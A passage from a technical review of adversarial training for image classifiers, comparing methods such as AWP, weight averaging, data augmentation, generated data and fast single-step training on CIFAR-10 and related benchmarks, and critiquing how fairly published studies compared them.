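The TRADES gain partly comes from unequal settings. The 53.08% is exactly the score of the network that Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, which used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the AWP version used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues' five TRADES runs with the higher value averaged 53.94%, so AWP probably adds about 2.2 points to a well-tuned TRADES. For PGD-AT, Wu and colleagues trained both networks themselves, and the gain is 1.4 points. They picked each "best" result by its test score, separately for each attack, but did so for both methods.

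### Are flat minima the reason?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested the flatness argument across many methods. Plots of the loss around a network were a poor guide. The loss of a network trained with AWP looked flat in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones, and some changes made a network more robust without making its plot any flatter. The largest curvature of the loss, a common numerical measure of flatness, was no better, because rescaling one network's weights changed it from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

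They therefore measured how much the loss under attack rises when the weights change by an amount relative to their size:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The average is over random changes v, each limited in every layer to half the length of that layer's weights, with a new attack on the images for each change. A second measure uses the worst change the team could find instead of the average, and limits the size of the change far more tightly.

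During PGD-AT, the minimum became sharper as soon as robust overfitting began, so early stopping also gives a flatter minimum. Across all the trained networks, average flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with low loss on attacked test images. The correlation was only 0.54 for worst-case flatness, which AWP is designed to improve.

I don't think this settles the cause, because overfitting could sharpen the minimum and lower robust accuracy separately. There are also exceptions. A network with the SiLU activation, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had a sharper minimum than plain PGD-AT at the end of training (1.71 against 1.21) but was 2.8 points more robust. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, gave the flattest minimum of the 19 methods in the paper's main comparison, but its early-stopped network was 2.3 points worse than early-stopped PGD-AT.

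In the same comparison, Stutz and colleagues reported results for every method with and without early stopping. They used ResNet-18s throughout and attacked them with AutoAttack.

| Method | End of training | Stopped early | Gain over early-stopped PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 37.2% | 45.4% | – |
| MART | 39.0% | 45.3% | −0.1 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 1.0 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 46.5% | 1.1 |
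| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 1.2 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | 1.6 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 5.7 |

At the end of training, AWP leads PGD-AT by 8.5 points, but early stopping cuts the lead to one point. The team chose checkpoints on 500 test images and scored them on a different 1,000, which avoids the bias of scoring on the images used for selection, but a sample of 1,000 leaves a lot of noise. If two networks disagree on 100 of those images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about a point. The team also reported the best settings for each method, which probably helps the newer ones. Only the gain from unlabelled images is clear from this table alone.

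*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly concludes that AWP's gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, while large ones made it worse, apparently because the network used up capacity resisting changes to its weights. Wu and colleagues had also found that their largest perturbation produced a less robust network, even though it gave the flattest minimum and the smallest gap between training and test.

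### Weight averaging and learned smoothing

Weight averaging costs even less than AWP. Training proceeds as usual, but the program also keeps a second set of weights θ′ and updates it after every step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Testing uses the weights θ′, which never influence training. With a typical τ of 0.999, the contribution of any past set of weights halves every 693 updates, which is just under two epochs with batches of 128 images, or about seven with batches of 512.

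Gowal and colleagues found in 2020 that weight averaging improves robustness and makes the choice of epoch less critical. It does not remove robust overfitting, because overfitted weights gradually replace the good ones in the average. The gain varies a lot between studies. Stutz and colleagues measured 1.6 points, whereas Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, report that averaging raised PGD-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%.

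*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines weight averaging with distillation, which trains the model on a teacher's softer probabilities as well as the labels. The example commands for the paper's code, copied on the index Ecosyste.ms, load two teachers. Judging by the file names, one is an ordinary classifier and the other is the most robust checkpoint from an adversarial training run, so the method itself relies on early stopping.

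Across five datasets and three training methods, this raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68. PGD-AT usually loses more than two points of robust accuracy by the end of training, so the robust gains were presumably measured at the best checkpoints. The gain in clean accuracy is more striking, since TRADES improves robustness by a similar amount but loses clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues also checked for gradient masking using adversarial images made on other networks, since these images don't depend on the defended network's gradients.

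### Data augmentation after 2020

Three papers in 2020 found that cutout, mixup and similar changes to the training images did not help adversarial training, though they help ordinary training a great deal. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that these changes do help when combined with weight averaging.

The starting hypothesis was that averaging a model's recent weights helps most when all of those weights are good. Robust overfitting makes the later ones worse, so averaging should help more when combined with any technique that keeps robust accuracy steady, even one that doesn't raise the peak. Mixup was a convenient test because, in 2020 experiments, it had prevented most of the decline in robust accuracy without beating early stopping.

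Results on a WideResNet-28-10 supported the guess. Without averaging, mixup's best accuracy was clearly lower than that of the standard augmentation, which only shifts the image by a few pixels. With averaging, accuracy under the standard augmentation declined slowly after the learning-rate cut, while accuracy with mixup kept rising and finished higher.

CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another, worked best. With weight averaging, it raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points over a baseline that already used weight averaging, the TRADES loss and early stopping, compared with 0.91 points for mixup. Without weight averaging, its best checkpoint was about as robust as the baseline's. The evaluation followed Gowal and colleagues' 2020 procedure. Clean accuracy also rose, by an average of 1.54 points across CutMix and three other methods that cover or replace parts of the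 image.

A further experiment suggests why. Checkpoints from different points in a training run with augmentation had the same accuracy but classified different images correctly, so averaging them works somewhat like a majority vote. Three classifiers that are each right 60% of the time on a two-way question, with independent errors, would be right 64.8% of the time by majority vote. Checkpoints from one run share most of their errors, so the real benefit is smaller.

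Rebuffi and colleagues reproduced the 2020 finding that cutout with early stopping does no better than early stopping alone. Their results changed the conclusion, since a technique that looked useless by itself became useful in combination. In an earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), they wrote only that it contradicted the 2020 papers "to some extent".

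Their best network reached 60.07% without any outside images. The previous record under those conditions was 57.14%, set by a WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020.

Li and Spratling reported in 2023 that augmentation can also beat the early-stopped baseline without weight averaging. Rice and colleagues had tried only cutout and mixup, so their results don't rule out a better-designed augmentation. Stutz and colleagues' result for AutoAugment, a learned set of rotations, colour shifts and similar changes, supports this only weakly, because the gain was 1.1 points on 1,000 images.

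### Unlabelled and generated images

More data has a larger effect than any of these changes. Carmon and colleagues introduced the usual method of adding it in 2019, semi-supervised training with 500,000 unlabelled images. This was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping in Rice and colleagues' tests. In Gowal and colleagues' controlled runs, extra images raised robust accuracy by about 7.5 points for both PGD-AT and TRADES, several times the difference between the two losses.

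Extra data may even make early stopping unnecessary. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared once they added Carmon's 500,000 images, and in Stutz and colleagues' table the last checkpoint with unlabelled images is as good as the best. In Rice and colleagues' run, however, accuracy still ended well below its peak. The runs differed in loss and schedule, among other things, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Weight averaging still helped Rebuffi and colleagues' network even when it no longer overfit.

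At the end of 2020, the five highest CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all used extra real images, and the top entry scored 65.87%. Researchers then turned to generated images. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million of them in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used up to 50 million from newer diffusion models.

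Training on generated images helps even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, plausibly because the classifier gains less from memorising individual images. An ordinary run of 200 epochs shows it each of the 50,000 images 200 times, which makes 10 million presentations in total. With 100 million generated images, a run ten times as long would show each image only once.

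The quality of the generated images matters too. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) ranked six million generated images by how easily a second network could tell them from real ones. It split the ranking into ten equal groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group plus the original data. Test accuracy under attack differed by up to four points between groups, and the most realistic images gave the best results.

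### How much of the leaderboard is due to the training method?

*Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a copy of the RobustBench table from 2024. The top entry, trained with 50 million generated images, scores 71.07% under AutoAttack, 17.7 points above the 53.42% of Rice and colleagues' network. The table also lists networks that differ from each other in fewer respects than these two, which allows closer comparisons.

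| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method and settings, 2020 to 2024 | WideResNet-34-20, no added images | 53.42% | 58.09% | 4.7 |
| Loss function | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million generated images | 67.31% | 67.73% | 0.4 |
| Extra real images | WideResNet-70-16, Gowal and colleagues' 2020 work | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 |
| 100 million older generated images to 20 million newer ones | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 67.31% | 3.9 |
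| ResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated images, 2021 work | 58.50% | 63.38% | 4.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated images, 2021 work | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.7 |
| Layer design | Depth 70, width 16, 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.4 |

The first row comes closest to comparing training methods alone, because it starts from early-stopped PGD-AT, keeps the same type of network, and uses no added images in either entry. The best result rose by 4.7 points over about four years. Most of that rise came within months of Rice and colleagues' paper, since Gowal and colleagues had already reached 56.82% on this network in October 2020 with TRADES, weight averaging and a smooth activation. New losses or attacks contributed less than the full 4.7 points, because the entries also differ in ordinary settings such as the schedule.

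The other 13 points of the gap come mainly from data, network size and compute. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on 100 million generated images scores slightly higher than the best WideResNet-34-20 trained without them.

These factors are hard to separate. At a fixed batch size, one pass through 50 million images takes 1,000 times as many updates as one pass through CIFAR-10, so large datasets only help with more computation. A WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights, against 36 million for a WideResNet-28-10, so each update also takes more computation. Two different groups trained the networks in the fourth row, possibly for different lengths of time, which may explain some of the difference that seems to come from the better generator.

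The leaderboard's "extra data" column can mislead because it marks only outside images, so the 71.07% entry is listed as having no extra data. A note beside the entry gives the 50 million generated images used in training, but anyone who filters by the column will compare it with networks trained only on the original 50,000.

Some training methods also help less when there is more data. AWP adds 1.4 points to PGD-AT but only 0.5 to self-training with unlabelled images, as one would expect if AWP and the extra data both mostly stop the network from memorising. TRADES is an exception, since it led PGD-AT by about a point in Gowal and colleagues' runs with or without extra images.

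### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size and generated data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises what appears to be this work. Accuracy rises with both network size and data, but the fitted curves level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class, so people misclassify them too.

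This qualifies the benchmark's assumption that a change within the limit never alters the true label. If such a change does alter the label for some images, 100% accuracy is the wrong target, and a network that reached it would give those images labels that people would dispute.

The study also included image quality in its scaling laws, measured by a score that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Better images made training more efficient, while poor ones limited how much a larger network or dataset could help. That fits the comparison above, in which 20 million newer images gave better results than 100 million older ones.

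In their own experiments, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 ImageNet classifiers, most of them without adversarial training, on visible changes such as geometric masks, image corruptions and artistic styles, rather than on small ℓ∞ perturbations. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points on average, and a network ten times larger lowered it by 13.4. Larger networks tended to have more data as well, so it is uncertain how much each factor contributed, and their relative contributions may differ for small ℓ∞ perturbations.

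### Are generated images too close to the test set?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that generated images inflate leaderboard scores. A very large generated dataset will contain images that closely resemble particular test images, so the network in effect trains on near-duplicates of the test. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" and give three pieces of evidence:

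- The generated datasets are much more similar to the test set than the original training images are, as measured by the features a network extracts.
- The test images that benefit most from generated data are those with the closest generated counterparts.
- Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

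The size of the generated dataset partly explains the first finding. A dataset of 50 million images contains 5,000 for every CIFAR-10 test image, while the original training set contains five. With that many, some generated images will be close to any given test image even if the generator has learned only what cats and trucks generally look like. The second finding could have a similar cause, because typical images have many close neighbours and may also be easier to defend.

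The third finding is the strongest. It suggests that most of the 50 million generated images contribute little, although one percent of them is still 500,000, as many as Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled pictures. Choosing images for their similarity to the test set uses information from that set, but generating the full dataset doesn't, so the finding doesn't show that the usual scores are inflated.

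The main question is whether the advantage is specific to these 10,000 test images. If the generator was not trained on them, its output should be no closer to them than to another 10,000 images from the same source, so the gain should carry over to new images of the same kind. In that case, the similarity is just how more data helps. The objection would be much stronger if the generator had been trained on test images, or if researchers had chosen generators or settings by their test scores. Testing the leading networks on newly collected images would distinguish these possibilities. The comparison would need to include networks trained without generated data, because the new images may be harder for all networks.

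Pan and Yao exclude generated data from their 2026 benchmark and cite this bias as one reason. Both also worked on *Rethinking RobustBench*, so their decision isn't independent support for it. Their other reason is that when one method trains on 50 million extra images and another on none, readers can learn little about the methods from the difference between their scores, even if the scores are accurate.

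## Re-implementing many methods under one set of settings

In their FastAT Benchmark, released in April 2026, Pan and Yao controlled the training settings as well as the data. They rewrote 21 methods in one codebase and trained them all with the same schedule and the same network on each dataset. Nineteen of these are fast methods, which train with an attack that needs much less compute than PGD. Many fast methods can fail suddenly, which PGD-AT rarely does.

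### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Replacing PGD-10 with a single FGSM step reduces each weight update from about eleven forward and backward passes to two. Mądry and colleagues' results seemed to rule this out, because their FGSM-trained network had no robustness against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter, who also found the early-stopping result, returned to FGSM training in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They started each FGSM attack from a random perturbation and reported that this trained networks as effectively as PGD did, with much less computation.

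The random start doesn't reliably prevent this failure, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) documents it in detail in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch. More frequent checkpoints showed that the fall took about 75 weight updates. Over one stretch of 100 updates, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network also kept resisting the FGSM attack used in training, so nothing in the training loop revealed the failure. Robust overfitting is far slower and milder, and typically lowers PGD-AT's robust accuracy by several points over dozens of epochs.

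Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of several sizes. The network classified 91.3% of images correctly after a step of 5/255 but only 38.2% after a step of 3/255, although a smaller change ought to be easier to resist. PGD attacks limited to these same two sizes reduced its accuracy to below 0.2%. The network had learned the right labels at some distances from the original image but not at others, and PGD can stop at any distance within its limit. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting" and blame training attacks that always take the same large step.

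### The benchmark and its results

Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a pre-activation ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Every run lasted 100 epochs with batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 and label smoothing of 0.4. They held out 1,000 training images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet, and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images. They repeated each run with three random seeds, measured accuracy under AutoAttack and several other attacks, and recorded training time and memory.

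PGD-AT with weight averaging had 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 26.90% on CIFAR-100 and 19.77% on Tiny-ImageNet. The table compares it with three of the best fast methods. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images, FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations found earlier in training, and LIET removes information about the label from the training attack.

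| Dataset | Method | AutoAttack | Gap to averaged PGD-AT | Standard error of gap | Clean accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NuAT | 50.10% | −0.39 | 0.14 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LIET | 49.99% | −0.50 | 0.12 | −1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | −0.60 | 0.10 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LIET | 26.64% | −0.26 | 0.12 | −7.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-PGI | 26.29% | −0.61 | 0.13 | −1.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LIET | 19.88% | +0.11 | 0.11 | −3.3 |
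| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-PGI | 19.55% | −0.22 | 0.11 | −0.2 |

The standard errors are calculated from the published spread across seeds. With three runs per method, a gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be unlikely to arise by chance. On CIFAR-10, the gaps for LIET and FGSM-PGI are clearly above that threshold, and NuAT's is just above it. LIET's deficit on CIFAR-100 is larger than either method's standard deviation but only about twice the standard error of the gap, so it could be due to chance. LIET's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller than the variation between runs.

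These methods took 33% to 42% as long to train as averaged PGD-AT, and their robust accuracy was only about half a point lower. On CIFAR-100, LIET nearly matches PGD-AT's robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 7.2 points lower (last column). FGSM-PGI is slightly less robust but loses only one point of clean accuracy.

The ranking of methods also depends on the attack used to evaluate them. On CIFAR-10, six fast methods beat averaged PGD-AT under PGD-10, with LIET ahead by 1.6 points, but none beat it under AutoAttack.

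Some averages hide runs that failed completely. ELLE, which penalises curvature in the loss, scored 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two runs at 47% and one at 3% would give those figures. By the same arithmetic, the failed run would have scored about 37% under 50-step PGD, so even a long PGD attack would have missed most of the drop in robustness.

The benchmark's Tiny-ImageNet table omits another failure, that of a method called N-AAER. Pan later gave its score as 8.74%, with a standard deviation of 11.65. These figures fit two runs much better than three. Two runs would have scored 17.0% and 0.5%, the latter being what random guessing achieves on a dataset with 200 classes. With three, one run would have had to reach 22% and beat every other method in the benchmark.

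The final scores understate how often training collapsed. Pan used the released training curves to identify 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the network's current weights collapsed. The averaged weights never collapsed in seven of these runs, and collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in the other four. Plain FGSM training still scored 37.28% in the benchmark because weight averaging and checkpoint selection preserved a usable network. Early stopping therefore also limits the damage from catastrophic overfitting, though the FGSM network's 69% clean accuracy suggests that it had stopped learning too soon.

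### Two scores for PGD-AT

Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method and that neither gave any method an advantage. But their tables list PGD-AT twice, and the version without averaging scores only 44.33% on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% in 2020 with early-stopped PGD-AT on the same type of network, also without averaging.

An unlucky seed can't explain this, because the benchmark's three runs have a standard deviation of 0.08. The plain network looks more like a late checkpoint. It has 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.4% PGD-10 accuracy. Rice and colleagues' logged ResNet-18 had 81.1% and 52.6% near its best epoch, and 83.3% and 48.1% at the end. That would be odd, because Pan and Yao say they chose every checkpoint by its robust accuracy on held-out images. Their learning-rate schedule may have contributed, since it rises and then falls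 smoothly, and Rice and colleagues found that smooth schedules gave slightly worse best checkpoints.

According to Pan and Yao's project page, each run loads one configuration file shared by all methods and another specific to its method. The plain version's own file may therefore turn off averaging, and perhaps label smoothing. Comparing the two PGD-AT files would show what else differs.

The benchmark's main conclusion on CIFAR-10 depends on the baseline. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods beat plain PGD-AT, but none beats the averaged version. Pan and Yao's claim that single-step methods can "match or surpass" PGD-AT is therefore much easier to support against the plain version. The averaged version is the fairer baseline because the fast methods also used averaging. If the plain network is a late checkpoint, the 6.2-point difference between the two PGD-AT rows overstates what averaging adds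 to early-stopped PGD-AT.

The shortfall is clear on CIFAR-100, where Wang and Liu's PGD-AT networks scored 25.02% and the benchmark's plain version scored 21.44%. It nearly disappears on Tiny-ImageNet, where the two studies' scores were 17.07% and 17.04%.

### Are shared settings fair?

Training every method with the same recipe shows which works best with that recipe. Someone choosing a method may instead want to know which would work best after each is tuned, and that ranking could differ. For example, Pang and colleagues found that a higher weight decay helped PGD-AT three times as much as it helped a fast method.

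NuAT is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst of all 19 methods on CIFAR-100, with 14.41%, and it scores 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao describe the rankings as broadly stable across datasets, which is hard to reconcile with NuAT's results. Pan later found that a related loss also failed on CIFAR-100 at the strength that had worked on CIFAR-10, but became competitive when its main penalty was reduced by about two-thirds. NuAT may therefore have failed because of one badly chosen setting.

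Applying weight averaging to every method also benefits some more than others. It helps a collapse-prone method more than a stable one, because the averaged weights can stay robust after the current weights have collapsed. Rebuffi and colleagues had already shown in their work on data augmentation that averaging can change how much another technique helps.

Re-implementation also leaves it unclear why a method does well or badly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, claimed to outperform all previous fast methods. In the benchmark, the two versions of their approach score 48.64% and 45.35% on CIFAR-10, below the older methods NuAT and FGSM-PGI. The original comparison may have favoured the new approach, or the benchmark's recipe may suit it badly. Pan and Yao also included four methods that Pan had helped to develop, among them LIET, the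 best fast method on two of the three datasets. Researchers usually know how to get good results from their own methods, which can give those methods an advantage even when the researchers intend to treat every method equally.

### Resetting the weights after a collapse

Pan's weight-reset method shows what happens when only the new method gets tuned. Its base is a single-step method with the training loss

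$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

where CE is cross-entropy with label smoothing, and z_c and z_a are the logits for a clean image and its attacked copy. Z_c and Z_a stack these logits for a batch of B images. The middle term is a nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and resembles NuAT's penalty. The last term is essentially the logit-pairing penalty from 2018. Both strengths, γ and m, increase during training.

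This loss worked well when training stayed stable, but two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Pan therefore added a safeguard that checks PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the safeguard replaces the current weights with their running average. Pan chose 8 because accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in stable runs but always dropped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of a collapse.

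The reset works because the average changes slowly. Each update replaces 0.05% of it, so an epoch of about 383 updates replaces 17%, and two epochs replace 32%. If the program acts after the first bad epoch, most of the average still comes from before the collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered a reset in time, and the network finished with an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the first reset came one epoch later and the network finished at 7.9%.

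The complete method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. It beat every method in the benchmark, including averaged PGD-AT, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. One training run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest earlier fast methods and about two for PGD-AT.

But Pan reused the benchmark's published scores for the other methods and tuned the two penalty strengths separately for each dataset. On CIFAR-100, these were some of the results:

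| γ | m | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Not stated | 11.20% |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 26.10% |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 26.57% |
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 27.15% |

LIET scored 26.64% in the benchmark. The new method trails it in the first three rows and beats it only in the last, by 0.51 points. A similar search might have improved LIET as well. Pan reports this search as AutoAttack scores and doesn't mention using separate images for it, so the choice may have been based on the test set. The final four runs had a standard deviation of only 0.04 across seeds, but that doesn't correct for unequal tuning.

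The reset did not contribute to the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results, because it was never triggered in those runs. On CIFAR-10, all four runs with the safeguard finished between 50.2% and 50.6%, but it intervened in only one. The other seed that had collapsed without the safeguard did not trigger a reset this time. Pan notes that adding measurements changes the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which runs collapse. The direct evidence for the safeguard is therefore limited, and Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

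### One set of hyperparameters for every dataset

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fast method should work on a new dataset without tuning, because tuning uses up the time the method was meant to save. The benchmark's timings support this, since three LIET runs on CIFAR-10 take longer than one run of averaged PGD-AT.

Their own method, SORA, picks a different step size for each colour value, at random between zero and a limit α*. It adjusts the limit according to how much the gradient changes along the attack:

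$$\alpha^*=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-\rho}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

Here g is the gradient before the step, p contains the signs of its entries, and g′ is the gradient after the step. If the gradient doesn't change, ρ is 1 and the program uses the maximum, α_max, which is set to 16/255. With α₀ set to 0.02, a ρ of 0.5 lowers the limit to about 10/255. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the adjustment adds almost no computation. In practice, the program smooths ρ over recent batches.

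On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum, α_max, for almost all of training, and changing α₀ hardly affected the result. Teymourian and colleagues therefore calibrated the adjustment on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which many fast methods collapse. Across 27 combinations of three settings, PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST ranged from 19.9% to 46.9%. They then used one combination on every dataset, which had the best PathMNIST score (45.6%) of the nine with the same α_max.

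They also searched for better PathMNIST settings for competing methods:

- They tried five strengths for GradAlign, which penalises gradients that change direction near an image. None gave more than 8.7% under PGD-10.
- ZeroGrad, which ignores small gradients in the attack, reached at most 16.4% across five settings.
- They tried ten combinations for AAER, which penalises attacked images whose loss is unexpectedly low. The best three all gave 32.6%. Six others gave 18.64% with or without an attack, because the network always answered with the most common class.

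These searches make it less likely that SORA led only because its competitors had bad settings. They still favour SORA somewhat, since its fixed settings came from the dataset where the others struggled most. The larger number of combinations isn't unfair in itself, because SORA has more settings than GradAlign or ZeroGrad.

SORA also doesn't lead in every comparison. With one of the networks tested on PathMNIST, ELLE scored 39.9% under AutoAttack and SORA 34.8%, although SORA's clean accuracy was nine points higher. ELLE worked best with a penalty of 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 4,000 on PathMNIST, so requiring one setting for every dataset would put it at a disadvantage. TRADES, included as a stronger multi-step reference, scored 18.64% on PathMNIST both with and without an attack. PGD-AT reached 47.0% there, so TRADES almost certainly needed different settings.

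### Testing the parts of DyART

Another way to compare methods is to add the parts of a complicated one to a simpler one and test each combination. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) did this in *Does simple trump complex?* for DyART, a 2023 method that tries to increase each image's margin, its distance to the nearest decision boundary. They used a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They left out the weight averaging and ten million generated images that the original work used, so that these wouldn't obscure the effect of the loss.

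The simpler method estimates the margin from one gradient calculation:

$$R \approx \frac{z_{\text{correct}}-z_{\text{rival}}}{\|\nabla_x z_{\text{correct}}-\nabla_x z_{\text{rival}}\|_1}$$

If the logits are 5 and 3 and the denominator is 50, the estimated margin is 0.04, or about 10 colour levels. The method raises the loss for images whose margin is too small. DyART refines this method by starting with ordinary training and then using an exponential penalty that is largest for the smallest margins. It finds the boundary with FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and softens the boundary to save computation. It also calculates more accurately how the margin changes with the network's weights.

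The table gives the most robust network that Brooks and colleagues report for each combination. The first attack is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| With ordinary training first | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| With ordinary training first and exponential penalty | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
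| With FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| With FAB and softened boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Full DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Under Auto-PGD alone, the exponential penalty beats full DyART by almost 16 points. Under AutoAttack, only full DyART has any real robustness. Brooks and colleagues still conclude that starting with ordinary training and using the exponential penalty greatly improve robustness, but they base that conclusion on an attack that failed against those networks.

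A likely reason is the size of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the margin stays the same. But the simpler method treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights, so it can keep lowering its loss by making the logits larger. Large logits can disable a cross-entropy attack without making the network more robust. In line with this, a 40-fold increase in the weight of the exponential penalty raised accuracy under Auto-PGD from 26.8% to 49.3% but left accuracy under AutoAttack near zero. Brooks and colleagues did not test this explanation.

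They suspect that DyART is robust because it calculates more accurately how the margin changes with the weights. This is plausible, but judging by their descriptions, none of the variants kept all of DyART's other parts, so several things changed at once. They also report no repeat runs. They include no PGD-AT baseline either, so we can't tell from the 33.2% whether DyART beats early-stopped adversarial training on a VGG-16.

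### A protocol for comparing methods

These studies and the earlier ones suggest six requirements for a fair comparison. No study meets all of them.

| Requirement | Met by | Partly met by |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budget for every method, including the baseline | None | Stutz and colleagues, Brooks and colleagues, Teymourian and colleagues |
| Checkpoints and settings chosen on held-out images | Gowal and colleagues | Rice and colleagues, Pan and Yao, Pan, Brooks and colleagues |
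| Several seeds for every method | Wu and colleagues, Wang and Liu, Pan and Yao, Pan | Pang and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues, Teymourian and colleagues |
| Best and final checkpoints both reported | Rice and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues, Yan and colleagues | None |
| AutoAttack plus an adaptive attack on each method | None | Pang and colleagues, Stutz and colleagues, Pan and Yao, Pan, Brooks and colleagues, Teymourian and colleagues |
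| Computation reported | Pan and Yao, Teymourian and colleagues | Pan |

Methods can be tuned equally without using identical settings. Each could get the same number of training runs or the same amount of computing time, with its final settings chosen on held-out images. A fixed number of runs favours slow methods, while fixed computing time lets fast methods try more settings. Fixed computing time makes more sense for fast methods, because they are designed to save it. Brooks and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for the simple margin loss, but when they tested additions to it, they mostly varied only the learning rate. They describe choosing models on validation images, but the caption of their results table refers to the test set.

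Selecting on held-out images also requires a strong enough attack. One of Pan's collapsed networks had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, but 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack on test images. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution. But the network never trained on the held-out images, so a simpler explanation is that PGD-10 was too weak. A large search makes this problem worse, because trying more settings raises the chance of finding one that defeats the selection attack without improving robustness. Running AutoAttack on the few best candidates, still on held-out images, would catch many of these cases with modest extra compute.

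Reporting both the final and the best checkpoint would help explain results such as the benchmark's 44.33% for plain PGD-AT. If the two scores were nearly equal, either the checkpoint selection had failed or the schedule had produced a weak network from the start. A large difference would point to ordinary robust overfitting and rule out a late checkpoint as the cause of the 44.33% result.

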